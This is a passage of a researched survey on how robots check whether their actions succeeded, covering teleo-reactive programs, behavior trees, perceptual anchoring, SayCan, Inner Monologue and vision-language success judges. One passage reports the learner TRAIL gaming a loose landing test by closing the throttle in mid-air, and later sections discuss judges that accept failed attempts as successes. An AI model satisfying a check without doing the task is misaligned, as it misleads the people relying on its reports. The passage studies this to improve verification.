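Benson admits that the assumptions usually don't hold, particularly the one about independent attempts. If box 2 is actually a heavy cabinet, the tenth push will fail for the same reason as the first. The cabinet also breaks the assumption that a failed action makes its condition false, because the robot stays behind the cabinet, facing it, and rule 2 keeps turning its wheels. Shakey's action routines would have given up after three tries. Benson correctly observes that any other control program with the same sensors would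 face similar uncertainty, but a program with a time limit could at least stop pushing.

### Simulated builders and a robot in a corridor

Nilsson's group tried the method in Botworld, a simulated flat world where robots join bars into structures such as triangles. To pick up a bar, a robot has to reach the line that crosses the bar's middle at right angles, turn towards the bar, approach it and grab it. Each robot worked whenever its structure was incomplete and otherwise stayed still. If another robot did part of the job, the first carried on from there.

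The group also ran its programs on a real robot, a Nomad 100 with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors. The robot followed walls and corridors despite occasional extreme errors in its range readings, people walking past and deliberate attempts to confuse it. The programs needed very few changes when the group moved them from a simulator to the robot.

These results show that the method can cope with unreliable readings, but Nilsson doesn't say how many attempts succeeded or failed. The tasks also suited the sensors, since a ring of range-finders directly measures the distance to a wall. Deciding whether a particular box blocks a particular door is much harder.

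Because the programs could recover, they often worked even when they contained mistakes. Programmers could therefore miss an error in a program until they used it as part of a larger one.

### Learning what the actions do

Benson wanted agents to write programs like these for themselves. His system, TRAIL, plans backward from a goal as STRIPS did, but it has to learn what its actions do. Each description it learns contains an action, an effect, and the conditions under which continuing the action should produce that effect. When TRAIL can't make a plan, it watches a teacher complete the task.

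In one Botworld example, a simple program acting as the teacher turned the robot away from a bar's midline, backed it up to the line, turned it towards the bar and moved it forward to grab it. From this, TRAIL learned that backing up gets a robot to the midline. On the next task, its robot backed up while facing the midline and moved further away. When the robot had backed up for much longer than usual, TRAIL treated the action as a failure and added the condition that the robot must not be facing the midline.

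Shakey's designers had no algorithm for correcting a faulty operator in this way. TRAIL did so in simulation. To detect failures that left every condition unchanged, it used the time an action normally takes. Over 43 runs of 60 bar-grabbing tasks each, the share of tasks it completed without the teacher rose to about 94 per cent.

In a flight simulator, TRAIL learned an odd way to land. It had observed the teacher descend and then use an action called "stop", which closes the throttle and applies the brakes. TRAIL began to use "stop" in the air, where the brakes did nothing, but with the throttle closed the plane usually glided down, landed and came to a halt. TRAIL detected the mistake only when a plane that had been climbing or descending steeply stalled and crashed. Until then, every landing had passed the goal test, because the test checked only whether the plane was on the ground and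 nearly stationary.

### Three towers

In Nilsson's 1994 experiments, the robots checked their conditions against a model they built from sensor readings. He warned that a program could become unstable if its actions also changed the model directly. Shakey's BLOCK routine had changed its model directly, using the goal formula.

Nilsson (2001), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, describes a design that keeps the model tied to the sensors. It has three parts, which he draws as towers:

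- The perceptual tower contains rules that derive new facts from those already in the model.
- The model tower stores the facts, from simple sensor reports at the bottom to abstract statements at the top.
- The action tower contains teleo-reactive programs, which test their conditions on the model.

His example is a robot hand that stacks lettered blocks in a given order. Sensors report only which block is on which, which blocks are on the table, and which block the hand is holding. One perceptual rule, in simplified form, then works out which blocks are clear:

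`no block is on y, and the hand is not holding y → Clear(y)`

Other rules build on one another to derive that a whole stack is in order. A truth-maintenance system continuously deletes any fact that the rules can no longer derive. If a person lifts block C off block A, the sensors no longer support `On(C, A)`, so the system deletes it and everything that depended on it. Shakey's software checked such dependencies only when a program fetched a fact.

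A perceptual rule could derive BLOCKED for the door from the measured positions of the box and the doorway, so no action routine would need to record it.

This works in Nilsson's example because the hand's sensors cover the whole table. If Shakey turned its camera away from the door, no sensor reading would support the box's position, BLOCKED would disappear, and the robot would conclude that it had to start again. Keeping the last observed position would prevent this, but it could be out of date. The rule for clear blocks can also cause errors, because it counts a block as clear whenever the sensors report nothing on top of it. If they miss a small block on top of C, the robot will conclude that C is clear.

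### Conditions that flicker or pass too quickly

Checking a condition all the time gives sensor noise more chances to disrupt the robot's behavior. Suppose box 2 counts as in front of the door when it is within six inches of the middle, and its measured distance jumps between five and seven inches. The robot will repeatedly stop and start pushing again. Nilsson assumes that the Botworld conditions have hysteresis, so a condition that has become true stays true through small changes. The box might have to come within six inches to count as in front of the door, but still count until it is more than a foot away.

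Another kind of oscillation can occur without any noise. A program can branch like a tree when there are several ways to reach a goal, and two of its rules may then be equally close to the goal. If one turns the robot left and the other turns it right, a robot that keeps switching between them will make no progress. Benson prevents this with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

"Continuous" checking usually means checking many times a second, so the robot can miss a condition that is true only between two checks. A robot that turns at 30 degrees a second and checks ten times a second turns three degrees between checks, so it will probably miss a condition that requires it to face within 0.1 degrees of some direction. Benson's agents either loosened the condition or slowed down as they came close to meeting it. Loosening the condition sometimes made it so weak that the next action was no longer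 appropriate.

Some goals shouldn't count as achieved just because they are true for a moment. Benson defined level flight for TRAIL as an altitude of 125 to 175 feet with a climb rate close to zero. But a plane about to start falling also has a climb rate of zero for an instant. The teacher lowered the throttle and the flaps before switching on a controller that held the plane level. The climb rate often passed through zero during those early steps, so TRAIL learned that reducing the throttle achieves level flight. Benson had no way to express a goal that must stay true for some time.

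Checking conditions more often doesn't help when the robot can't sense them. The fifth rule of the door program sends the robot to the room with box 2 before the robot can see the box, so the program must either look up the room in a stored record or search the rooms.

Nilsson thought the main limitation was the amount of computation, because the robot keeps evaluating conditions irrelevant to its present situation. He also left open how a robot should avoid making some condition true while it pursues a goal, and how it should handle conflicting goals.

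### TeleoR and several tasks at once

Keith Clark and Peter Robinson extended Nilsson's language to deal with some of these problems. Their paper *Concurrent Task Programming of Robotic Agents in TeleoR* describes programs whose conditions are queries to a store of facts, which the robot updates from its sensors. After each update, the robot looks again for the first rule whose condition it can derive from the stored facts.

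TeleoR lets a programmer control how long an action lasts. An "until" rule can continue after a higher condition has become true, so a robot could push box 2 well into the doorway instead of stopping at the edge of the permitted area. A "while" rule can continue after the condition that started it has become false. This is useful when a rule for picking up a block requires the block to be on the table, because lifting the block makes that condition false.

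Several tasks can also run at once. In the main example, two robot arms build towers from numbered blocks on three tables. Each arm can reach its own table and a shared one between them. Before a task starts certain procedures, it must reserve the arms and tables it needs, so the arms don't collide over the shared table. Tasks wait in a queue, which ensures that each gets its turn.

A task may give up an arm only after reaching a stable subgoal, an idea that Benson and Nilsson introduced. Having block 3 on block 1 is a stable subgoal because no other tower needs those blocks, but holding block 3 is not, because the next task would have to put it down to free the arm. Clark and Robinson used the program to control a two-armed Baxter robot that built towers from real blocks while a person helped or hindered it.

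The programmer still has to choose compatible tasks. If one task is to block a door and another is to keep it clear, no way of sharing the arms will satisfy both. TeleoR also does not make a robot give up a hopeless task. Clark and Robinson describe a robot that has to get close to a bottle. If someone keeps moving the bottle away at the last moment, the robot will chase it until its battery runs out.

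Any proof that a program will succeed must therefore include assumptions about the surroundings. Dongol, Hayes and Robinson (2014) developed a logic for such proofs that treats time explicitly, and a partly automated method for proving that an agent makes progress towards its goal, in *Reasoning about goal-directed real-time teleo-reactive programs*. Their rules separate what the program relies on from what it guarantees. A proof about the door might assume that people leave the box alone long enough for the robot to complete a push, and that the sensors report the box's position within a fixed delay. If either assumption is false, the proof no longer applies. Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019) expressed properties such as Nilsson's in a standard logic of time, and used them to prove things about TeleoR procedures, in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*.

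### Success tests and behavior trees

In 1987, James Firby had proposed a different way to check results. Each of his reactive action packages contains a test for success and several methods of achieving it, and lists the circumstances that suit each method. The robot runs the test first. If the test fails, the robot carries out a suitable method and runs the test again, without assuming that the method worked. If the test still fails, the robot can try another method.

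A package for blocking a door could contain one method for pushing the box and another for asking a person to move it. A separate test would check whether the door was blocked, so finishing a push would not by itself count as success. But if the test reads a stored record, its result can still be out of date. Nilsson also points out that Firby's system checks its surroundings at separate moments, whereas a teleo-reactive program is written as if it checked them continuously.

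Behavior trees combine frequent checking with reports of success and failure. Programmers first used them for characters in computer games, and many robots now use them. A signal called a tick repeatedly travels down from the top of the tree, and each part that it reaches reports "success", "failure" or "running". Two kinds of node do most of the work:

- A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running.
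- A fallback node tries its branches in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running.

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, a 2017 book by Colledanchise and Ögren, shows how to turn a teleo-reactive program into a tree. Each rule becomes a sequence of its condition and its action, and a fallback node holds the rules in their original order. On each tick, the fallback node tries the rules in order until it finds one whose condition is true. That rule's action reports "running", so the node skips the remaining rules. The next tick starts again with the goal. This translation covers only the simplest programs. It leaves out the arguments that Nilsson's programs could take, such as which box to push, as does *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020).

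A tree can also respond to reports of failure. In an example from Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot that can't enter a building through the front door tries the back door. In a plain list of rules, the programmer would have to add a condition that detects the failure. A tree can limit how often an action may fail or how long it may run. With a 30-second limit on pushing, Shakey could give up on the heavy cabinet and ask for help.

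Colledanchise and Ögren also find trees easier to change than long lists of rules, because programmers can build and test each branch separately. In the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, robots had to take products from a shelf. A team from KTH in Stockholm used behavior trees and got the best result of the four teams with the same model of robot. This shows that trees are practical, though the result also depended on how well the robot could see and grip the products. In 2017, Rethink Robotics, which Brooks had co-founded, released software that could build a tree from a person's demonstration and let users inspect and correct the tree.

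Some behavior trees use nodes with memory, which record that a branch has succeeded and don't run it again until the whole sequence or fallback has finished. This avoids repetition. But suppose the robot has to block one door with box 2 and then block a second door with another box. A sequence node with memory would record the first door as done. If someone then moved box 2 while the robot was working on the second door, the robot would finish the sequence and report success even though the first door was no longer blocked.

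## Anchoring: keeping a name attached to one physical object

A condition such as "box 2 is in front of the door" is useful only if the robot knows which of the boxes it sees is box 2. Pengi avoided this problem by describing objects only through their present relation to the agent, and Nilsson's programs relied on the perception software to identify them. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, pointed out that every robot with a symbolic component has to deal with the problem somehow, but that nobody had studied it systematically. They called it the anchoring problem, and solving it means keeping each symbol matched to the sensor data from one physical object.

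A planner uses the name BOX2 throughout a task, but the camera supplies patches of colour that change size and position whenever the robot moves, and vanish when somebody walks in front of the box. The robot has to keep the name linked to the same box despite these changes. This is narrower than Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, treat it as the part of symbol grounding that concerns particular physical objects, such as "cup-22", and leave out general properties such as "blue".

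### Names, measurements and the link between them

The theory has two sides. On the symbolic side are a set *X* of names, such as BOX2, and a set *P* of predicates, such as "red". On the sensing side are percepts. A percept is a collection of measurements that the robot assumes come from one object, for example a region of the image and the distances to its points. Each percept has attributes, such as colour and size, and each attribute has a range of possible values. A relation *g* lists which values fit which predicates, and the anchor connects the two sides at time *t*:

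```
g  ⊆  predicates × attributes × values
α(t) = (name, percept, signature)
```

The signature is the robot's best current estimate of the object's properties. The name stays fixed while the percept and the signature change, so the anchor needs a time index.

*Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of *g*. The system measures an object's colour as a histogram, which counts the object's pixels in each of several colour ranges. The predicate "red" fits an object if the sixth range has the most pixels, so *g* contains the entry ("red", colour, 6).

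This relation covers only predicates that apply to one object at a time. BLOCKED applies to three, so another program has to compute it, perhaps from the positions in the signatures of the box and the door. Anchoring therefore supplies the objects that a goal test measures, but not the goal or the test itself.

### Finding, tracking and reacquiring box 2

Coradeschi and Saffiotti identified three basic operations: find, track and reacquire. Suppose a person has told the robot that box 2 is a red box with a white mark:

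1. Find takes the name BOX2 and this description, and uses *g* to compare the description with each percept. When one matches, find creates an anchor. The robot can now drive to the position in the signature.
2. Track links the anchor to a new percept as each image arrives, and updates the position.
3. A pillar hides the box. No percept matches, but the anchor keeps its last signature, so the planner can go on using the name.
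4. A red box comes into view. Reacquire compares it with the stored signature and, if they match, continues the anchor under the same name.

The fourth step can go wrong if a colleague has just brought in a similar box. The robot may attach the name BOX2 to the new box and push that one to the door. Its goal test would then report success based on a current, accurate image, while the real box 2 was still behind the pillar. Shakey's goal test could be wrong because its record was old, but here the record is up to date and describes a different box, so checking it more often would not expose the mistake.

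Loutfi, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2005), in *Maintaining Coherent Perceptual Information Using Anchoring*, let sensor data start anchoring as well. An operation called acquire creates an anchor, with an arbitrary name, for any percept that matches no existing anchor. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a trial in which a robot patrolled corridors and inspected garbage cans with a camera and an electronic nose. It anchored two cans as Gar-1 and Gar-2 and smelled both. The vision system later gave the first can a new label, Gar-27, but the can's anchor was still Gar-1 and still contained the smell.

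Storing the smell is useful because the robot can't smell a can from across the corridor. But one anchor can then combine a current position with a smell from an hour ago. If somebody has emptied the can since then, the stored smell is wrong until the next inspection.

In the same trial, somebody removed a third can. Each anchor had a "life" value, which fell whenever the robot expected to see the object and didn't, and the robot deleted the anchor when the value reached zero. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a difficult problem, since it is unclear when a robot should give up on an object. The robot will forget a box that is only hidden if the value falls too fast, or plan to push a box that somebody took away long ago if it falls too slowly.

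### Two that fit, or none

Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, in *Have another look*, classified the ways in which a match can be ambiguous. They rely on the idea of partial matching, from Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*. A match is partial if everything the robot has observed fits the description but it has not yet observed some property. A red box is a partial match for "a red box with a white mark" if the mark could be on the far side. The right response also depends on whether the order is for any such box or for one in particular:

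| What the robot perceives | "A red box with a mark" | "The marked red box from before" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No match | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
| Only partial matches | Look from other sides | Look from other sides |
| One complete match | Take it | Take it |
| One complete match and some partial ones | Take the complete match | Take it, or first rule out the others |
| Several complete matches | Take any of them | More looking cannot settle it |

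In recoverable cases, the robot pauses its main plan and makes a smaller plan to get the missing information. Suppose it is looking for a marked green gas bottle and sees two green gas bottles, but can't see a mark on either. The planner starts with three hypotheses: the first bottle has the mark, the second has it, or neither does, which it rates as less likely. It then produces a branching plan for looking at the bottles from different positions until only one hypothesis remains. The robot attaches the name and returns to its main plan.

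Broxvall and colleagues tested this on a mobile robot with a colour camera, in a room with gas bottles. The project aimed to lead to a robot that finds dangerous bottles in a burnt building. The robot searched the room and found a bottle that it couldn't see from its starting position. In a harder test, it anchored a bottle with a mark, went out into a corridor and came back. By then, its position estimate from odometry was too poor to show which of two bottles was the right one, and the mark was out of sight. The robot inspected both bottles and chose correctly. It also chose correctly when the experimenters had moved the bottles or added another one while it was away.

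In the last test, the two bottles were identical. The robot corrected its estimate of its own position, then used the bottle's remembered position to pick the right one. This worked because the bottles had not moved. If somebody had swapped them while the robot was in the corridor, it would have picked the wrong one with no sign of the mistake. Broxvall and colleagues describe these runs as successful but don't say how many they attempted, so the tests show that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it does.

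An outdated description is harder to deal with than an ambiguous one. If somebody paints over the white mark on box 2 after giving the order, the robot will look at the box from every side, reject it, and search the rest of the building. If it finds another red box with a mark, it will take that one and treat it as the ideal case, a single complete match. Broxvall and colleagues acknowledge that a changed object, a wrong description or a misleading reflection can make the robot misjudge which case it is in. Their recovery method relies on that judgement, so it can't correct the mistake.

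### Objects that move while hidden

Early systems often matched objects by comparing words such as "red" and "large", which discards most of what the sensors measured. Persson and colleagues compared the measurements directly. Their system scores each pair of a new percept and an old anchor between 0 and 1 on category, colour, size, position and the time since the robot last saw the object. Two of the formulas are:

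```
position score = e^(−distance)
size score     = sum of the smaller dimensions / sum of the larger ones
```

For the size score, the system compares the two heights, the two widths and the two depths, and adds up the smaller and the larger value of each pair. In a made-up case, box 2 measures 0.9 by 0.9 by 0.6 metres. While the robot is away, a colleague moves it three metres and puts a slightly flatter box of the same colour in its place:

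| Candidate | Colour score | Size score | Position score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box 2, three metres away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| The other box, 0.5 metres high, in the old place | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Almost any way of combining these scores will choose the wrong box. Ignoring position would be no better, because the robot then couldn't tell two identical boxes apart even when neither moved.

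Persson and colleagues trained a program to combine the scores. A person watched staged scenes, some with identical objects, and marked which old anchor, if any, belonged to each new percept. This produced 5,400 labelled comparisons. After training on 70 per cent of them, the best of four learning methods classified 96.4 per cent of the rest correctly. Including the time since the last sighting improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

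The high figure measures agreement with a person's judgement on single comparisons, not the share of objects that keep their names through a whole task, where one wrong match is enough to lose track of box 2. The random split could also have put comparisons from the same scene into both training and testing.

Matching alone failed when a hand covered an apple and moved it. The system lost the anchor apple-1, and when the apple reappeared somewhere else, the system named it apple-3. Persson and colleagues therefore added a second program that reasons about hidden objects. It keeps a set of possible positions for each one and assumes that a hidden object moves with whatever covers it. With this addition, the system recognized the reappearing apple as apple-1. It also tracked a small block through a shell game, in which a person hid the block under one of three identical containers and shuffled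 them.

In another demonstration, a gloved hand covered one ball and revealed a second that it had been holding all along. The system correctly treated the second ball as new, but the two balls looked different. The reasoning program also passed only the average of the possible positions to the other program. If the block was equally likely to be under the left or the right container, that average would be on the bare table between them.

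Liang, Choi and Kwok (2021), in *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring*, used hand-written rules to keep track of objects that had gone out of view. Their method did better than existing models on 1,371 videos in which a system had to locate one particular object. They also used it on a robot arm that assembled a gearbox.

All these methods require the robot to see at least whatever moves the object. If someone swaps two boxes while the robot is out of the room, it has no evidence from which to infer the swap.

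### Maps that accept any description

The classifier that Persson and colleagues used knew 101 kinds of household object, and its top-ranked label was correct 73.4 per cent of the time. Newer robots can use open-vocabulary models, which are trained on pictures paired with text and can search for nearly anything a person describes. Many systems store the results in a 3D scene graph. The survey *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a graph whose nodes are objects or places tied to parts of a 3D map, and whose edges are relations such as "next to" or "contained in". A node serves much the same purpose as an anchor, and the edges add the relations between objects that *g* left out.

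The new models make *find* much easier, since nobody has to write down which colour values count as red. They help less with *reacquire*. In *OpenSplatGraph* (2026), each node has a lasting identifier, a label, a position and a bounding box, and the program compares a new object only with existing nodes that have the same label. If the model labels box 2 "box" today and "crate" tomorrow, the program won't compare the "crate" with the existing node for box 2.

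According to Rotondi and colleagues, most systems that handle changing scenes keep one node per object and update its properties. This saves space, but one wrong match gives a node the properties of another object. They also find that most systems keep a single estimate of the world even when it is unclear which observation belongs to which object. Broxvall's planner, by contrast, had kept several hypotheses until the robot looked again. If a system keeps them permanently, the number of combinations grows very fast with each ambiguous sighting, and Persson and colleagues had rejected an earlier anchoring method for this reason.

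A robot also has to notice when something has changed. *DGSG-Mind* (2026) points out that several earlier systems do this by comparing shapes or brightness, which can fail when an object is partly hidden or its appearance changes. It also compares what the objects are.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HSGNav*, separate things that rarely move from things that often do. Furniture gets permanent nodes in the 3D map. A small object gets only a revisable record attached to the furniture it was on, with pictures and a description. To find a mug, the robot works like this:

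1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picks the stored pictures that best fit the request.
2. The robot drives back to where it took the best picture, moves to within a metre of the furniture and takes three new views.
3. The model compares the old and new pictures with the request and answers "present", "misidentified" or "absent".
4. If the new views contradict the record, the robot stops using it but leaves the rest of the map alone.
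5. It then looks for another record, inspects surfaces that it has not yet seen well, or explores new areas.

Liao and colleagues also built a test for changing scenes, with 210 searches in seven simulated homes. In each run of ten searches, the robot has to find the same object three times, and the object changes location twice in between. They report that HSGNav did substantially better than earlier methods on this test, and about as well as its competitors on an older test in which nothing moves.

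This is progress on outdated records, the fault that affected Shakey most. However, HSGNav merges two sightings into one record only if they clearly show the same object in the same place on the same piece of furniture. When a mug moves from the table to the desk, the robot creates a new record with no link to the old one. It finds the mug again because the mug fits the request, and an identical mug would fit equally well. Box 2 would also be difficult to track because it is as big as furniture but people push it around, and the method for withdrawing records applies only to small objects.

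### Recognition without identity

Recognition has improved greatly since 2000, but keeping track of which object is which over time remains unsolved except under favourable conditions. A robot can keep a name on the right object if the object looks different from everything nearby, stays where it was, or is moved by something the robot can follow. If somebody moves two similar boxes while they are out of sight, the robot's images may not contain enough information to tell which is which. Santore and Shapiro studied how people identify objects they can't tell apart by looking, and based their method on the knowledge and cues that people use. A robot could likewise reason that a box full of books has probably not gone far. But such knowledge only makes one answer more likely, and a robot that keeps a single estimate can't record that it is unsure.

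Often this doesn't matter. Somebody who asks for a mug will usually accept any clean one, so recognition is enough. It does matter if box 2 contains somebody's papers. Engineers have a much older remedy for such cases: labeling the object. Some of the earlier work on tracking hidden boxes used printed tags that a camera could read. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a parcel with a radio tag, which a tag reader identified while two cameras measured the parcel's position. A tag on box 2 would identify it whenever the robot came close enough to read the tag, provided nobody had moved the tag to another box.

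## Language models that choose robot skills

Keeping a name attached to the right object helps only if the person's request mentions that object. Someone who tells a kitchen robot "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't mention a sponge or what to do with one. A large language model can often fill in these missing details, but it may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, which restricts the language model to choosing among skills the robot already has.

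### Multiplying two scores

Each skill has a short English description, such as "pick up the sponge", and receives two scores. The first comes from the language model, which can calculate how probable a given piece of text is as a continuation of other text. SayCan gives it the request and the steps chosen so far, and it scores every skill's description as the next step. The second score estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's present situation. For picking things up, this estimate comes from a value function, a neural network that learned from earlier successes and failures and takes the current camera image as input. The robot runs the skill with the highest product:

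```
score = P(description is the right next step | request, steps so far)
        × P(skill succeeds | present situation)
```

Suppose the robot is across the kitchen from the sponge. The language scores below are made up, as are the network's output of 0.23 for picking up the sponge and the score of 0.95 for finding it. The real score for finding it would depend on distance. The other values follow Ahn and colleagues' settings. They rescale the network's output *v* for picking up as (*v* − 0.2) / 0.3, so 0.23 becomes 0.10. They always give putting something down a score of 1.0 and "done" a score of 0.1.

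| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model alone would have chosen to pick up the sponge first, even though it is out of reach. SayCan instead drives to the sponge, adds "find a sponge" to the list of steps and scores every skill again. With the sponge in view, *v* might rise to 0.44, which becomes 0.80, and picking it up would then have the highest score. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

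Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. An attempt counted as successful if at least two of three raters agreed that it was. In the mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of the requests and carried out 74 per cent successfully. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 per cent. Without the second score, only 67 per cent of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. Performing the skills could be much harder than choosing them. SayCan planned correctly for all 21 requests that involved drawers, but the robot completed only a third of those requests.

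### A list of steps without a check

SayCan did not separately test whether a step had worked. When a skill ended, its description stayed on the list of steps even if the skill had failed.

If the gripper slips off the sponge, the list still contains "pick up the sponge", so the language model will probably favour bringing it to the person next. The robot can drive there, and putting something down always counts as possible, so it can finish without delivering anything. The camera image does affect the scores, since the value function may show that the sponge can still be picked up. But the language model is likely to give that skill a low score because the list already includes it. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan may lack the feedback it needs when a skill fails or the surroundings change.

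PLANEX, Shakey's plan executor, also relied on a record, but Shakey's action routines updated that record with some of what the sensors detected. SayCan's list contains only what the robot has tried. SayCan also relied on known object locations, so "find a sponge" meant driving to the sponge's coordinates. If somebody had moved the sponge, the robot would have gone to the wrong place, as Shakey could with box 2.

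The language model's score for the word "done" largely determined when the robot treated a task as finished. The model had to learn when to use that word from examples in its prompt. In a text-only simulation, 10 per cent of plans were correct and ended properly when the prompt contained no examples, compared with 88 per cent when it contained 17. On long tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, for instance after bringing only one of two objects.

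### Inner Monologue: reporting results to the planner

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, added the missing feedback as text. After each step, other programs wrote into the language model's prompt whether the step had worked or which objects were in view. In the kitchen, the first kind of report came from a success detector, a learned model that judges from images whether a task has been done. It worked in four steps:

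1. One network received an image from before the skill, an image from after it, and the skill's description. It estimated the probability of success.
2. If the probability was below a threshold, the prompt received a line reporting failure.
3. Otherwise, a second network looked through all the skills for the one that best matched the change between the two images.
4. The detector reported success only if this was the skill that the robot had been trying to perform.

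The second network was meant to reduce false positives, which are failed attempts that the detector counts as successes. If the robot picked up an apple instead of a can, the first network might accept the attempt because the gripper was full, but the second could still match the images to "pick up the apple".

In 120 kitchen trials, SayCan alone completed 30.8 per cent of the tasks, and adding the detector raised this to 48.7 per cent. In trials where people deliberately made skills fail, SayCan alone completed none of the drawer tasks, while the version with the detector completed 44.4 per cent. Adding a list of visible objects, supplied by a person, raised the overall figure to 60.4 per cent. The more accurate of two automatic recognisers missed 28 per cent of the objects, so the 60.4 per cent figure is better evidence of how much an accurate list would help than of what the robot could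 do alone.

Testing only the latest step misses damage to earlier work, such as a tower of blocks that the robot knocks over. In a simulated version, the language model therefore began by listing the relations it wanted, such as one block being on top of another, and a program tested all of them after every action. The robot stacked all the blocks in 4 per cent of trials with only a list of objects, 10 per cent with a test of the latest action, and 26 per cent with a test of every relation. PLANEX rescanned its table for much the same reason. Huang and colleagues' program read the blocks' true positions from the simulator, which a real robot can't do.

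The test on a real table was cruder. A cube counted as stacked if its measured centre was horizontally within three centimetres of the intended spot. Huang and colleagues chose this loose limit because the measured centres were often wrong. The cubes were four centimetres wide, so one that had fallen beside the tower would be at least four centimetres off. It would fail the test if measured accurately, but an error of a little over a centimetre could make it pass.

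A report that a skill failed also doesn't explain why it failed. In one trial, the robot couldn't lift a purple block that the experimenters had made too heavy. After a person told the language model that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one. Shakey would have needed the same hint about a heavy cabinet. Sometimes the language model ignored the reports and chose skills for objects that weren't there.

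### Reasoning models paired with motor models

Many newer systems replace the separate skills with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs motions directly. A separate vision-language model divides the request into steps and passes them to this network. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such a pair. Gemini Robotics 1.5 controls the movements, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 does the high-level reasoning, estimates progress and detects success.

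Google's current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can direct any vision-language-action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that it plans the steps, follows continuous video of the robot, and determines when to move on or try again. The same model therefore plans the task and assesses whether it succeeded, mainly from what the cameras show. In one example prompt from Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, the developer asks the model for the time at which the task was successfully completed, or for an empty answer if it never was.

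Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds the moment of an event such as completion with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. When it has to place progress in one of five equal brackets between 0 and 100 per cent, it is right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. These are Google's own tests, and neither number measures how often ER 2 reports success in videos that don't show it. A model could make that mistake even if it is good at finding the moment of success in videos that do.

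Delay matters too, because a model may correctly detect that a cup is full only after it has overflowed. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) therefore tests success detection both with unlimited time and with the model's delay counted. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, says that the model "Knows when a task is complete", but the model card of the same name (2026) rules out using it for safety-critical work.

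*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes Pigey, a system that uses a reasoning model to direct a motor model named π0.5. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 alone completed 12.8 per cent of the tasks. With Pigey, it completed 44.3 to 53.3 per cent, depending on which of nine reasoning models did the planning, so even the best combination failed nearly half the time. With ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's robotics model, as the planner, the system completed 48.0 per cent, the same as with the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash.

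The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists reasoning models from many other groups. One of these models, Embodied-R1.5, runs a planner, a grounder and a corrector in a loop.

The judge in such a system may be an ordinary vision-language model with a prompt. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether the robot has completed a command, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the allowed answers. Shakey's BLOCKED formula had no equivalent of "uncertain". Under the prompt's conditions for success, an object that has been picked up must touch the gripper and not the table, and an object that has been put in a container must touch the container and not the gripper. A judge that used only the container condition would accept an apple leaning against the outside of a bowl. Both conditions also depend on contact, which is hard to see in an image.

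### How often a judge accepts a failure

Some researchers count a detected failure as the "positive" result, so a false positive is a successful attempt wrongly flagged as a failure. *Guardian* (2025) presents a detector with a false-positive rate, in this sense, of 9 per cent. It detects 76 per cent of failed attempts and accepts the other 24 per cent as successes. The 24 per cent figure matters more when a robot is deciding whether to move on.

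How far to trust a verdict of "success" also depends on how good the robot is. Applying Guardian's rates to 100 attempts gives:

| Attempts that really succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of "success" verdicts that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 72.8 | 4.8 | 6% |
| 50 | 45.5 | 12.0 | 21% |
| 20 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 51% |

The judge is therefore least reliable for the skills that most need checking. Retrying can increase the chance of a false "success". If Shakey kept pushing a cabinet it could not move, and a judge with these rates assessed each push independently, the chance of at least one false "success" in five tries would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75 per cent. In practice, the pushes would look much alike, so a judge that rejected the first would probably reject the rest, although a false "success" on the first push would end the task immediately.

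Guardian's figures come from a few datasets, some made by its developers. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them with real robots. Each model received the instruction and a video or still images, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Guardian scored 0.85 on one dataset from its developers but averaged only 0.63.

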